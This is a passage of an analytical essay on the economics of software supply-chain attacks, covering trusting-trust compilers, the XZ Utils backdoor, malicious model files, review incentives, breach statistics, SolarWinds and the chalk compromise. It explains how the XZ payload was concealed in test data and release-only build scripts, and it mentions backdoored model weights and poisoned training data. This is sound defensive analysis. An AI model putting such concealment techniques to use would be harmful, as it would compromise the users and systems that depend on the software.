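3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B and A will normally look quite different, because different compilers produced them. But if s really is the source of A, they should behave the same way and so produce the same output from the same input. C should therefore be identical to A. If A contains a backdoor that isn't in s, C will differ from it, since A took no part in making C.

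Wheeler sets four conditions. The defender must have reason to believe that neither T nor the machines that run the test contain the same hidden behaviour as A. T must interpret the language as s requires. Settings that affect the output must match. The compiler that s describes must always produce the same output from the same input, so it can't, for example, stamp the time of compilation into its results.

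One objection to the first condition is that Wheeler has only moved the problem from one compiler to another. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) lists the need for at least one trusted compiler among the method's limitations. Wheeler answers that T can contain malicious code as long as none of it targets A. The defender can choose T after the attack has taken place and repeat the test with several other compilers, so the attacker would have to have corrupted them all in advance. This seems right, and it makes Thompson's conclusion too strong. People can check code they didn't write if they have several sources that are unlikely to be corrupt in the same way.

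In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the test to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted one. He knows of one practical use outside his own work, on a small compiler called GNU Mes. Its testers got identical results on three Linux distributions, but they used versions of GCC each time, which limits how independent the checks were. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that an ordinary build tool other than the compiler can carry Thompson's attack, which a test that varies only the compiler won't detect. According to Wheeler's paper, the same test can be applied to a whole system, though with much more effort.

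Passing the test proves only that a program matches its source. Somebody still has to read the source, and Cox doubts that many people do. He writes that almost nobody checks whether downloaded programs match their published code, and that attackers therefore have far easier options than Thompson's attack. He adds that much less goes wrong than one would expect given how carelessly people install software. The argument from trust explains why a malicious dependency is so powerful, but it doesn't predict how often anyone will plant one.

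### XZ Utils: trust earned over years

People can earn trust in order to abuse it, which weakens Thompson's advice to trust the people who wrote the software. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) describes how open-source projects, which often don't know contributors' real names, may promote an anonymous account to maintainer after a run of good contributions. Someone was already using this method to gain a project's trust when the paper appeared.

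XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux distributions include. For years its lead maintainer was a volunteer, Lasse Collin. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work. Other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. None of these accounts had any visible software history outside the campaign. Collin eventually gave Jia Tan maintainer rights. Version 5.6.0, released in February 2024, contained a backdoor that remained in version 5.6.1.

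The real target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't need XZ, but several distributions had modified it to work with systemd, which manages a Linux machine's services, and this change caused it to load XZ's compression library as well. The attacker's code therefore ran inside the program that decides who may log in, so the attacker didn't need to get past the login barrier in the table. The backdoor let anyone who held one particular secret key run commands on the server without an account.

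The attacker hid most of the payload in compressed files among the project's test data (Patrakov, 2024). Compression projects need damaged and unusual files for testing, so unreadable data looked normal there. The instructions for extracting the payload were in a build script included in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that distributions download, but not in the public repository. Release archives often include generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra script was not a warning sign. The script acted only when it detected the kind of build that distributions use to make packages, so many developers who compiled XZ themselves would have got a clean copy.

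Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while looking into something else. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), described "a few odd symptoms" on a test version of Debian. Logins took too much processor time, and a tool for finding memory errors was reporting errors. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the fault to XZ itself and published his findings on 29 March 2024.

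Freund thought it unlikely that somebody had hijacked the maintainer's computer, because the same person had discussed supposed fixes for the resulting errors on several mailing lists (quoted in Delalande, 2024). Signatures would not have helped, since the attacker had a maintainer's rights. In the same discussion, Liguori (2024) thought the attacker clearly had access to the signing key, and advised against trusting even older archives from the project's site.

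The XZ attacker probably gained very little, although the case is often cited as proof of how well supplier attacks scale. The affected versions had reached mainly development editions of Linux when Freund found them, so w was close to zero. The potential was still enormous. If two years of work cost $500,000, an invented figure, then with the other values from the worked example the attacker would have broken even at 11 usable victims, out of the many millions of machines that run OpenSSH. XZ also shows that earning trust is slow and hard to automate. The dYdX attacker gained the same right to publish under a trusted name, apparently by taking over an account. Anyone who wants victims at low cost will prefer to steal trust, while the slower method makes more sense for an attacker who needs access to well-defended servers. We also can't tell from one lucky discovery how many similar attempts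 have succeeded. Freund noticed this one because its code was slow and caused errors, which a better programmer might have avoided.

### Model files that run code

For years, many AI model files were closer to programs than to data, although people who download a model tend to think of its weights as data. PyTorch, the machine-learning framework, traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions. This lets pickle store almost any Python object, but it also lets whoever wrote the file choose which functions run when somebody loads the model, even if they never use it. That code runs with the same authority as the person who loaded the model.

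Attackers do use this, though only a small share of models are malicious. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, ran a scanner for over three months on a copy of the Hugging Face hub inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The scanner analysed what the code in model files and dataset-loading scripts would do. Among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, it found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,700, and nine malicious dataset scripts. Some of the code gave an outsider control of the machine, and some stole passwords saved in the browser. These figures count files, not downloads, so they can't show how many people loaded a malicious one, and a scanner misses whatever it doesn't recognise.

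Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove the problem. A safetensors file starts with a short list giving the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no way to make it call a function. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's standard loading function has also restricted by default what a file in the older pickle format can call.

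Safetensors removes a model file's authority to run code on the user's machine, which is a larger improvement than any signature could offer. It doesn't remove behaviour hidden in the weights, and it doesn't cover program code that comes with a model or the text of an agent's skills, which an agent may follow with its user's permissions. It also doesn't protect the packages that load and run the model. PyTorch's preview versions contained malicious code for five days in 2022, according to Trail of Bits. The code got in because a package on PyPI had the same name as one of PyTorch's own components and took precedence over it. In late 2024 an attacker got into the automated build process of Ultralytics, a computer vision package with more than a million weekly downloads, and used it to publish several malicious versions.

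## The argument from inspection: buyers cannot check what they depend on

Someone who read each new release before installing it would have had a good chance of spotting the malicious code in the dYdX packages, but hardly anyone does this. The argument from inspection holds that skipping the check is sensible for each buyer, and that makers who know this have little reason to spend money on security. If so, weak upstream security results from incentives rather than carelessness, and telling people to be more careful will change little. In the cost formula, makers' neglect keeps F low, and buyers' neglect keeps w high because nobody stops a malicious version before it is installed.

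### Paying for quality nobody can see

The theory comes from Akerlof's (1970) paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, which models a market where sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers don't. In the model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average quality of the cars on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the best of the remaining cars leave the market and the average falls again. At any price p, the average quality is p/2, which is worth only three-quarters of p to buyers, so no cars are sold.

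*The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, applies the "market for lemons" to software. In its example, 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 lemons worth $1,000 each are for sale. A buyer who can't tell them apart might offer $1,500, but no owner of a good car will accept that, and the price soon falls to nearly $1,000. Software vendors can likewise claim that their products are secure, but buyers have no reason to believe them and so no reason to pay more. Vendors earn more by adding features and getting to market first, and careful testing delays both.

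The comparison isn't exact. Anderson and Moore add that many vendors don't know how secure their own software is. In Akerlof's model, cars still sell when buyers and sellers are equally ignorant, at a price that reflects average quality, so the theory doesn't predict that the software market will collapse. Most dependencies are also free, so they have no price that could fall. But Akerlof's point still applies that when buyers judge a product by the average of its group, the reward for quality goes mainly to the group. A maintainer who spends a month securing her release process imperceptibly improves the reputation of npm packages in general, and she would probably have gained more users by adding a feature.

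A used car's owner learns its quality by driving it, but a software component with a backdoor can work perfectly for years, and every update replaces it with something the user hasn't tried. This weakens the remedies Akerlof describes. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but open-source licences usually disclaim any warranty. A brand name works because disappointed customers go elsewhere, but they must first discover the problem, and XZ Utils had a good reputation until Freund published his findings.

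### Who does the work when everyone benefits

Users of a shared component could compensate for careless makers by checking it themselves, and one user who found a flaw would protect the rest. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) explains why users tend not to check. In Varian's model, each party chooses how much effort to put into a system, at a cost c per unit, and receives a benefit v if the system works. The outcome depends on how the efforts combine.

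| Case | Reliability depends on | Who determines it | Closest fit among dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | The party with the highest v/c | Users searching different parts of a shared library for flaws |
| Best shot | The largest single effort | The party with the highest v/c | Users checking one release of a shared library for planted code |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | The party with the lowest v/c | Maintainers along a chain of dependencies |

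In the total-effort case, let P be the probability that the system works and P′ the increase in P from a little more effort. Each party wants more effort until v × P′ = c, but doesn't mind who supplies it. The party with the highest v/c wants the most, so it does all the work while the others free ride. A planner would count everyone's benefit and add effort until (the sum of all the v's) × P′ = the lowest c. The best-shot case leads to the same result.

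Suppose the chance of failure after x units of effort is e^(−x), and each user loses ten times as much from a failure as from a unit of effort. A single user works until the chance of failure is 10%. For a thousand such users, it would be best for the group to reduce the chance to 0.01%, which takes four times as much effort in total, but they also stop at 10%. Varian proves more generally that as the number of identical users rises, the best level of effort for the group rises but the actual level stays the same. So the more users a library has, the further its review falls short of what would be best for them as a group.

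If an attacker can get in through any maintainer in a chain of dependencies, the least careful one sets the level of security. An average npm package in 2018 relied on 39 maintainers. Nobody gains by taking more care than the least careful person, so everyone matches the lowest effort. Varian shows that this causes no shortfall in security if the parties are identical and settle on the best of several possible outcomes. But maintainers differ. One may be paid to look after a package her employer relies on, while another may be a volunteer who stopped using his own package years ago. A longer chain is more likely to include someone like him, and Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as parties with differing costs join.

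A company that wants a safer chain should therefore help its worst-placed maintainer or stop using that maintainer's software, because more care by the best maintainers won't make the chain safer. Anderson and Moore draw a similar lesson from Varian's work, that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers.

### What it would cost to read every update

Consider a company that wants to review every update to its 1,000 dependencies. All the values below are invented.

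| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Updates per dependency each year | 10 |
| Time to review one update | 2 hours |
| Cost of a reviewer's hour | $100 |
| Company's yearly chance of a loss from a malicious update | 1% |
| Size of that loss | $5 million |
| Share of malicious updates that review catches | 80% |
| Companies using the same dependencies | 10,000 |

The company receives 10,000 updates a year. Reviewing them takes 20,000 hours, or about eleven people working full time, and costs $2 million. The company's own expected loss is 1% of $5 million, or $50,000. Review would prevent $40,000 of that loss, so the company would spend $50 for every dollar it saved.

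Across all 10,000 companies, the expected loss is $500 million. A single review would prevent $400 million of that if everyone heard the result before installing the update, repaying its cost 200 times over. Split equally, the review would cost each company $200 and save each $40,000. Yet each company does better by not contributing. If the others pay, it saves the $40,000 anyway, and if they don't, its $200 buys a review of only one update in 10,000.

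The assumption that all these companies share the same dependencies is generous, but the conclusion holds without it. If only one company in ten used a typical dependency on the list, the review would still prevent about $40 million in losses. The group would break even on the review with just 50 companies.

The same numbers explain why companies review some updates and not others. On average, a review costs $200 and saves the company $4, so it is worthwhile only for an update at least 50 times as risky as the average. Reviewing every update would make sense for a single company only if each review cost less than $4. Human reviewers are too expensive for that, but automated ones may not be.

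### What developers do

*Trusting code in the wild* (Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 285 developers who had contributed to widely used packages in Rust, a programming language whose users tend to care about safety. Only 24% said they always or often review incoming code before adding or updating a package. These developers probably know more about dependencies than most, so the share among ordinary users may well be lower.

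Their reasons resemble the calculation above. In twenty-nine responses, developers said that reviewing every change is too hard, given the number of dependencies and the time it takes. In five, they said that malicious or vulnerable code is too rare to justify the effort. In thirty-two, they said they relied on the community and its tools to keep packages safe, although some respondents suspected that this trust was misplaced. Developers also reported ways of saving effort, such as skimming a list of changes or checking updates to an old dependency less closely than a new dependency. Checking updates less closely helps an attacker who takes over an established package. The survey doesn't suggest that developers had simply overlooked the problem, but it doesn't prove that they weighed the effort against the risk either, because people can give sensible reasons for something they do out of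 habit.

Many developers judge the author instead. About half (51%) said that contributors' reputations always or often affect how carefully they review. But they may not know those contributors well. Hamer and colleagues showed respondents the names of developers and compared the answers with records of who had worked with whom. The records showed a link in 1,375 cases, usually that both people had edited the same file within 30 days. In 41% of these cases, the respondent had never heard of the other person. This fell to 12% when one had reviewed the other's code. Attackers can also build a reputation, as Jia Tan did over more than two years.

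Others may assume that the project has checked its own code. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, tested this assumption on the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. They counted a change as reviewed if GitHub showed that someone other than its author had approved or merged it. Only 9% of packages had full review for every sampled update. A fifth of the updates contained at least one file missing from the project's public source code, the kind of gap the XZ attacker relied on.

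Buyers who want something better than reputation can consult a security score, but the scores don't agree very well. Albrecht and Reitmann compared their own index with OpenSSF Scorecard, an established rating of projects' security practices, on 92 popular Python packages and found a correlation of about 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also cite a study in which projects with higher Scorecard ratings had more known vulnerabilities, probably because people examine popular projects more closely. This is another example of the lemons problem, because a careful project can look worse than a neglected one.

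Simple checks sometimes work. Schmid and colleagues describe how developers caught a malicious release of ctx, a Python package, because its public source code hadn't changed for years. But they conclude that most updates get "blind approvals".

### Choosing a model from 2.7 million

People who choose AI models face the same problem with less information. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held about 2.67 million public model repositories on 28 February 2026. Users can sort them by downloads or likes, but of the 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and large enough to contain a real model, only 66,909 (7%) had two or more likes.

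Among those, Wu and colleagues found that popular models had more code examples and longer model cards, the pages where makers describe their models. They trained a program to recognise popular models from 31 features of this kind. Given one model from the top tenth by downloads and one from the bottom four-fifths, it would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time. None of the features measured how well a model worked, and only one, the use of safetensors, directly concerned whether the file was safe to load. Well-known makers may write better cards, so this doesn't show that a good card causes downloads, but an attacker can write a good card too.

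Popularity is a poor guide even to qualities that buyers could measure. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis (classifying text as positive, negative or neutral). The correlation between a model's download rank and its accuracy was never above 0.27, and in some tests it was negative. About 88% of makers overstated their models' performance. Anyone with a few hundred labelled sentences could discover the overstatement, yet the top 100 of the 1,207 models the researchers found received more than 99.99% of the downloads. If users don't test accuracy, they are unlikely to test for a backdoor, which is far harder to find in a model's weights.

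The documentation seldom helps. Kadasi and colleagues found that 96% of the 500 model cards had no information about bias, risks and limitations. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which only 14% disclosed their training data. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), a review of earlier research, reports that the 1,000 most popular models had much better documentation than the 1,000 least popular, and that documentation influences which models people choose. Makers therefore have some reason to write good cards, but this does not give them a reason to make their models secure.

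### What a bill of materials leaves out

Governments and industry have tried to give buyers more information through the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components and how they relate. It is mainly useful after someone has discovered a problem. When PyPI withdrew LiteLLM 1.82.7, a company with complete and current lists could search them for that version within minutes, even if LiteLLM was a transitive dependency.

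The list is much less useful before anyone has discovered a problem. It names the components but, as Schmid and colleagues point out, doesn't help a developer identify the untrustworthy ones. It can also miss an attack entirely. Abu Ishgair and colleagues note in *SoK: A Defense-Oriented Evaluation of Software Supply Chain Security* that a compromised build system can make a program malicious without changing which libraries it depends on. The list of dependencies then stays the same, so SolarWinds could have sent its customers an accurate bill of materials with the malicious update.

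An AI inventory, such as the G7 group's, could show a company that its customer-service assistant was built on a base model later found to be compromised. But a company can list only what it knows. If the model's maker never disclosed the training data, the company has to leave that entry blank or guess, and even a complete entry doesn't show whether someone poisoned the data.

In the lemons analogy, a bill of materials lists the car's parts but doesn't show whether any of them are sound. It could still make inspection cheaper by showing companies which components they have in common, since the 50 companies in the earlier example that could profitably share a review would first have to find one another.

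### Inspectors with a reason to look

Buyers can rely on an inspection by someone they trust, as most people do with drinking water. In Varian's model, the party with the most to gain acts alone if its gain is large enough. In the worked example, a bank with an expected loss of $2.5 million a year, 50 times the ordinary company's, would break even on the whole $2 million review. If the bank published its results in time, everyone else would be protected free of charge. This is a good objection, and it means the argument from inspection predicts too little review rather than none.

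Albrecht and Reitmann draw on earlier work on trust, according to which recommendations can pass from person to person only if the last one in the chain rests on direct knowledge. For a software package, this means that someone must have inspected it. If a developer installs a package because it is popular, and it is popular because thousands of others reasoned the same way, there may be nobody who has. Each additional user who reasons this way makes the package look safer without inspecting it.

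The inspector also needs a reason to be thorough. Anderson and Moore report a study of companies that sold certificates of trustworthiness to websites. About 3% of all websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those certified by one large vendor, so a buyer who relied on that vendor's certificate would have done worse than one who picked a site at random. Dishonest sites had more use for a certificate, and even honest ones could shop around for the easiest test.

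Companies with a reason to inspect software don't always have a reason to share their findings with everyone. Anderson and Moore describe two firms that bought information about software flaws and passed it to the vendor and to their own subscribers at the same time. Such a firm could make its subscriptions more valuable by leaking a flaw that would harm non-subscribers. Companies that sell protection against malicious packages have a better incentive, because publishing a discovery advertises their product. Socket's findings about the Tensorlake worm, for example, reached people who had never paid Socket. A registry could share its findings with all its users at once if it had enough to lose from distributing malicious code.

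## The sceptical case: most intrusions are direct and most reach is wasted

Investigators who trace break-ins back to their origin mostly find something other than a supplier. If reuse, trust and the difficulty of inspection made it easy to attack through suppliers, investigators should find them fairly often. Sceptics also point out that attackers exploit only a small fraction of the systems a supplier attack reaches, that the typical malicious package is an obscure fake, and that somebody usually has to break into the supplier directly first.

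### How attackers got in

Mandiant is a Google-owned security company that organisations hire to investigate break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. The shares below cover the investigations in which Mandiant identified how the attacker first got in.

| Entry point | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 32% | Attacker uses a publicly catalogued software flaw |
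| Other | 13% | Software supply-chain compromise, password guessing and several more |
| Voice phishing | 11% | Attacker deceives someone in live conversation |
| Prior compromise | 10% | A different attacker had already gained access |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | Attacker logs in with valid credentials obtained elsewhere |
| Web compromise | 8% | Hijacked websites, malicious advertisements and the like |
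| Email phishing | 6% | Attacker deceives someone by email |
| Insider threat | 6% | Employees or contractors misuse their access |
| Third-party compromise | 5% | Attacker enters through another organisation's accounts or systems |

Software supply-chain compromise is one of at least five methods that together account for 13% of intrusions. Even if it accounted for the whole 13%, adding third-party compromise would bring the share of intrusions through suppliers to only 18%, and the true figure is probably well below that.

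The recent change in phishing is harder to reconcile with the argument from reuse than any single share is. Bulk email is the standard example of a scalable attack, yet email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Voice phishing, which needs a live person for every target, rose to second place. Google's analysts have refined these categories, so labelling may explain part of the shift. But Mandiant also attributes it to automated defences, which cope much less well with live conversations. These attackers apparently found a higher success rate worth the extra labour.

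Direct attackers can also spread a fixed cost over many victims, without compromising a software supplier. The flaws that Mandiant saw most often in 2025 were in internet-facing business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before SAP issued a patch, and six more did so afterwards. One criminal campaign used a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite to steal documents from many organisations and demand money. The downloader used in that campaign was the malware that Mandiant saw most often that year.

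### Why Verizon's figure is almost ten times higher

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, seems to contradict this. It found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. The figure was 30% a year earlier and 15% the year before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). Those numbers alone might suggest that half of all attackers now go through suppliers.

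Verizon's measure combines three kinds of breach:

- **A vendor's software runs on the victim's systems.** The attacker gets in through a flaw in that software, or through a backdoor that someone planted after compromising the vendor. SolarWinds is Verizon's example of a planted backdoor.
- **A vendor stores the victim's data.** The attacker breaks into the vendor, or logs in there with the victim's stolen credentials, as in a campaign against customers of the cloud data company Snowflake.
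- **A vendor has a connection to the victim's systems.** The attacker enters the vendor first and uses the connection to reach the victim. The American retailer Target suffered a breach of this kind more than a decade ago.

The first kind raises the total most because it includes accidental flaws. Verizon puts most breaches that began with an exploited flaw into this group. Under the strict definition, which requires the attacker to alter a component, those breaches are direct attacks.

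Verizon found third-party involvement in 48% of its roughly 22,000 breaches, or about 10,600. Exploited flaws were the entry point in 31% of about 20,000 breaches, or 6,200. If nearly all those flaws were in vendors' products, they would, by a rough calculation, account for more than half the third-party total. The remaining 4,400 or so, a fifth of all breaches, would include stolen cloud accounts and misused connections as well as planted backdoors. Exploited flaws also explain part of the recent growth in third-party involvement, which rose from 30% to 48% in the same year that the share of breaches starting with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31%.

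The two reports therefore agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Both attribute just under a third of cases to exploited flaws. When someone breaks into a company through a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, both Mandiant and Verizon record an exploit, but Verizon also counts the break-in as involving a third party because Microsoft made the product. Mandiant's 5% is based on how the attacker got in, while Verizon's 48% includes any break-in in which a supplier played a part.

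Removing every case that fails the strict definition would go too far, though. In 2025 attackers obtained access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the customer-management service Salesforce. The tokens let the add-on read customers' data, and the attackers used them to steal it. They didn't alter any component, so this was not a supply-chain attack in the strict sense. But one compromise gave them access to many companies, including Google and Cisco, which is the saving that the cost formula describes. The argument that attacking suppliers scales better therefore applies to more cases than the strict definition covers, but still to far fewer than 48% of breaches.

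### What the counts leave out

Comparing the two routes requires the cost per victim, but both reports count victims, not failed attempts or what attackers spent. Suppose that 95 of 100 victims were attacked directly, which cost attackers $50,000 each, and the other five were reached through suppliers at $5,000 each. The supplier route would account for 5% of victims but cost a tenth as much per victim. If those five had cost $500,000 each, the supplier route would cost ten times as much per victim, and its share would still be 5%.

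Some supplier attacks are also counted under other categories. Suppose a malicious package steals a developer's cloud password, and a month later someone uses it to enter her employer's systems. Under Mandiant's definitions, this would normally count as stolen credentials if the login is the first sign of trouble investigators find. If the thief had established a foothold and passed it to another group, it would count as a prior compromise. Victims of the malicious LiteLLM release in March 2026 could be counted in either category.

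Some victims are missing from the statistics. Verizon leaves out incidents that affect individuals and have no link to an organisation, which must exclude many hobbyists who install a bad package. A company that learns of a malicious package from a public warning may delete it and change its passwords without hiring an investigator. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) defines a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data, so an installation that exposed passwords doesn't count unless there is proof that someone took them. Verizon draws on almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers, but warns that its sample isn't representative and that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to be included.

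A large campaign can also appear as a single entry in these reports. Google began tracking 83 campaigns in 2025, and eight larger events in which unrelated groups did similar things. Mandiant had investigated incidents in 35 of the campaigns and six of the events. The Shai-Hulud worm is one entry on that list, although Verizon reports that it compromised more than 500 npm packages in September alone.

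Sceptics reasonably argue that attackers know their own costs far better than any statistician does. If compromising suppliers yielded usable victims at a tenth of the cost of direct attacks, profit-seeking criminals would switch to it until the saving disappeared. Most haven't switched, which suggests that the saving isn't available to most of them.

That is probably right, but it doesn't show that supplier attacks scale badly. There may be few suppliers that an attacker can compromise, and each one is harder to use again after the first attack. A criminal group may also get more victims than it can handle. If it can negotiate ten ransoms a month, a supplier attack that delivers 500 usable victims is worth little more than one that delivers ten, because most of the rest will change their passwords before the group reaches them. Scale is most valuable to attackers who can automate the last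 step or sell access to their victims.

### SolarWinds: 18,000 recipients and about 109 victims

The second objection is that conversion, the u in the cost formula, can be low. In SolarWinds, the most famous supply-chain attack, the attackers seem to have made further use of fewer than one in a hundred of the organisations they reached.

The attackers inserted their code into Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring product, while the company was compiling it, and customers received the code in ordinary signed updates during 2020. The code stayed inactive on a customer's machine for up to two weeks, then contacted a server the attackers controlled and identified the network it was on. The attackers could then send more tools or switch the code off, so they could review their victims before deciding whom to pursue.

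SolarWinds said that as many as 18,000 customers might have received the altered updates, according to Fortune (2021). In a joint statement on 5 January 2021, published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2021), the FBI and three other American agencies said they believed "a much smaller number" of the 18,000 had suffered further intrusion. They had identified fewer than ten federal agencies among those victims. They described the attackers as probably Russian and the operation as intelligence gathering.

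Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, gave firmer numbers at the White House that February. She said the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. That is about 109 organisations, or 0.6% of the 18,000. The investigation was still under way, so the final number may have been higher.

The attackers used 0.6% of their reach, so a sceptic would say they wasted more than 99% of it. But u is the share they could have used, and Neuberger said that the potential access went far beyond the known compromises. The attackers had a way into thousands of other networks and did not use it.

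The attackers had good reason to explore only a small share of Orion's customers. Spies want particular information, and most of those customers didn't have it. Every further intrusion also risked exposing the whole operation. If each organisation the attackers explored had a 1% chance of noticing them and raising the alarm, the chance that nobody had done so would be about 33% after 109 organisations (0.99^109) and about one in 23,000 after 1,000. At that rate, exploring another network is worthwhile only if it is worth more than 1% of everything the attackers still hope to collect. The campaign ended in roughly this way in December 2020, when FireEye, a security company the attackers had chosen to explore, noticed them and traced the intrusion to Orion.

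The attackers chose valuable victims. Fox (2021) reported in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* that they got complete access to files and email at the affected agencies and companies. House Oversight Democrats said in a statement that some of the affected technology companies had "the best cybersecurity in the world". Bing (2021) reported for Reuters that the attackers had breached a number of these companies to make it easier to reach other victims, so the companies were also useful as suppliers.

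If the operation cost $10 million, an invented figure, the attackers spent about $92,000 on each of the 109 organisations, plus the work of exploring each one. That is nearly twice the $50,000 per direct victim in the worked example, but few of these victims were ordinary companies. A group that wanted to breach nine federal agencies and several leading technology companies would struggle to do so one at a time for that price.

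SolarWinds is still a poor example of low-effort mass compromise. Skilled people had to explore each network by hand, so m was high. The altered update let the attackers choose from 18,000 organisations, but exploiting all of them would have taken far more work than exploiting one.

### Chalk and debug: two billion downloads and very little money

In September 2025 another attacker had far greater reach and made almost nothing from it. Chalk is a small npm package that colours text in a terminal, and debug prints messages that help developers find faults. Very many other packages depend on them. A maintainer of both received an email that appeared to come from npm's support staff, telling him to update his two-factor authentication. He entered his details on a fake site, and the attacker used them to publish malicious versions of 18 packages. Together these packages had more than two billion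 downloads a week.

The malicious code was designed to run in a web browser. When a visitor to an affected website made a cryptocurrency payment, the code replaced the recipient's address with the attacker's. Developers noticed quickly, and the malicious versions were gone from npm within hours. The attacker made under $50 by early tallies and several hundred dollars by later ones, either way less than the spam campaign in Herley's example earned.

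Two billion downloads a week is about 12 million an hour, so the attack had ample reach. But much of that traffic came from automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same packages, and lock files kept many projects on older versions. Even after a project installed a bad version, a theft could happen only if the project's owner published a website built with that version, a visitor made a cryptocurrency payment through the site, and the visitor overlooked the changed address. If each of these happened in one case in a hundred, only one installation in a million would produce a theft.

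The low yield here was a failure, whereas the SolarWinds attackers had a low yield by choice. The chalk attacker wanted money from any victim who had it and had no use for a list of promising networks. Some of the affected packages must have been installed on build servers and developers' laptops that held cloud keys and publishing credentials, but the malicious code didn't search for those secrets. Later the same month, the Shai-Hulud worm did search for them, and it spread to hundreds of packages. An installation that is useless to one attacker may be very useful to another, so u depends on the attacker's plan as much as on the victims.

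The attack was also cheap. A convincing email and a fake website might cost a few hundred dollars, in which case the attacker may have nearly broken even. Sceptics are right that reach isn't income and that the billions of downloads in headlines are a poor measure of damage, but an attacker with such low costs can afford many failures.

Criminals are also getting better at using access that the first intruder can't use. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by a Mandiant vice president (Kutscher, 2026), describes groups that gain access by simple means and hand it to others for ransomware attacks. The median time between first access and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. Prior compromise was the entry point in 30% of ransomware operations in 2025, twice the share of the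 year before. These handovers mostly follow direct methods such as malicious advertisements, but the same arrangement would suit an attacker who had compromised a popular package and had more victims than they could handle.

### Thousands of fakes that hardly anyone installs

The largest counts of supply-chain attacks consist mainly of malicious packages, and most of those never belonged to a trusted project. If ENISA's 24 cases are roughly the ones in which attackers compromised a real supplier, they make up about 0.2% of Sonatype's 12,000.

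The argument from reuse doesn't apply to fake packages. An attacker who alters an existing package such as chalk may reach every project that already depends on it, but no project depends on a new package with a similar name, so the attacker has to wait for people to install it by mistake. Download counts can make a fake look more successful than it is. npm's public counter includes automatic downloads by security scanners and by mirrors, which keep copies of the registry, so a fake with 200 downloads may have no human victims.

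Sceptics are right to object to treating the number of malicious packages as evidence of scale. A rise from 10,000 packages to 100,000 may show only that a few people have automated publishing fakes.

Fake packages can still be cheap per victim. Suppose developers type the name of a popular package a million times in a week, and one time in 100,000 they type a particular wrong name instead. A fake under that name gets ten installations. With u at 10%, one of them is usable. If the fake cost $100 to prepare and publish, and m is $1,000 as before, the victim costs $1,100, compared with $50,000 for a direct victim in the worked example. Even if only one fake in 20 survives long enough to get its ten installations, the cost per victim is $3,000.

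This attack is cheap but does not scale. To get 50 victims instead of one, the attacker needs about 50 successful fakes, and will use the most promising misspellings first. In Herley's terms, C(2x) is close to 2C(x). The attack also tends to catch careless or hurried developers rather than the staff of a chosen company, so u could easily be much lower than 10%.

The typical fake is also a poor guide to the rare attack on a real component. If 9,999 of 10,000 malicious packages had one victim each and the last had 100,000, the median would be one victim, and someone who looked at a random sample would conclude that malicious packages are harmless. Yet the last package would account for 91% of all victims. Data on victims is too scarce to show whether the real distribution is this lopsided, but a few packages in npm's dependency graph have vastly more reach than the rest.

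### Somebody has to break into the supplier

The SolarWinds attackers broke into a company before they altered its software, and the chalk attacker deceived a maintainer by email. Both would count as direct attacks if they had stopped there. The eslint-scope attack in 2018 began with stolen credentials, and the dYdX attack probably did too. Verizon describes a phishing campaign that hijacked 35 Chrome extensions in January 2025 and used them to steal data, affecting 2.6 million users, or about 74,000 per extension. Mandiant describes a suspected Chinese espionage group that broke into an online software provider through its web systems, then moved on to customers including a legal organisation and a government one.

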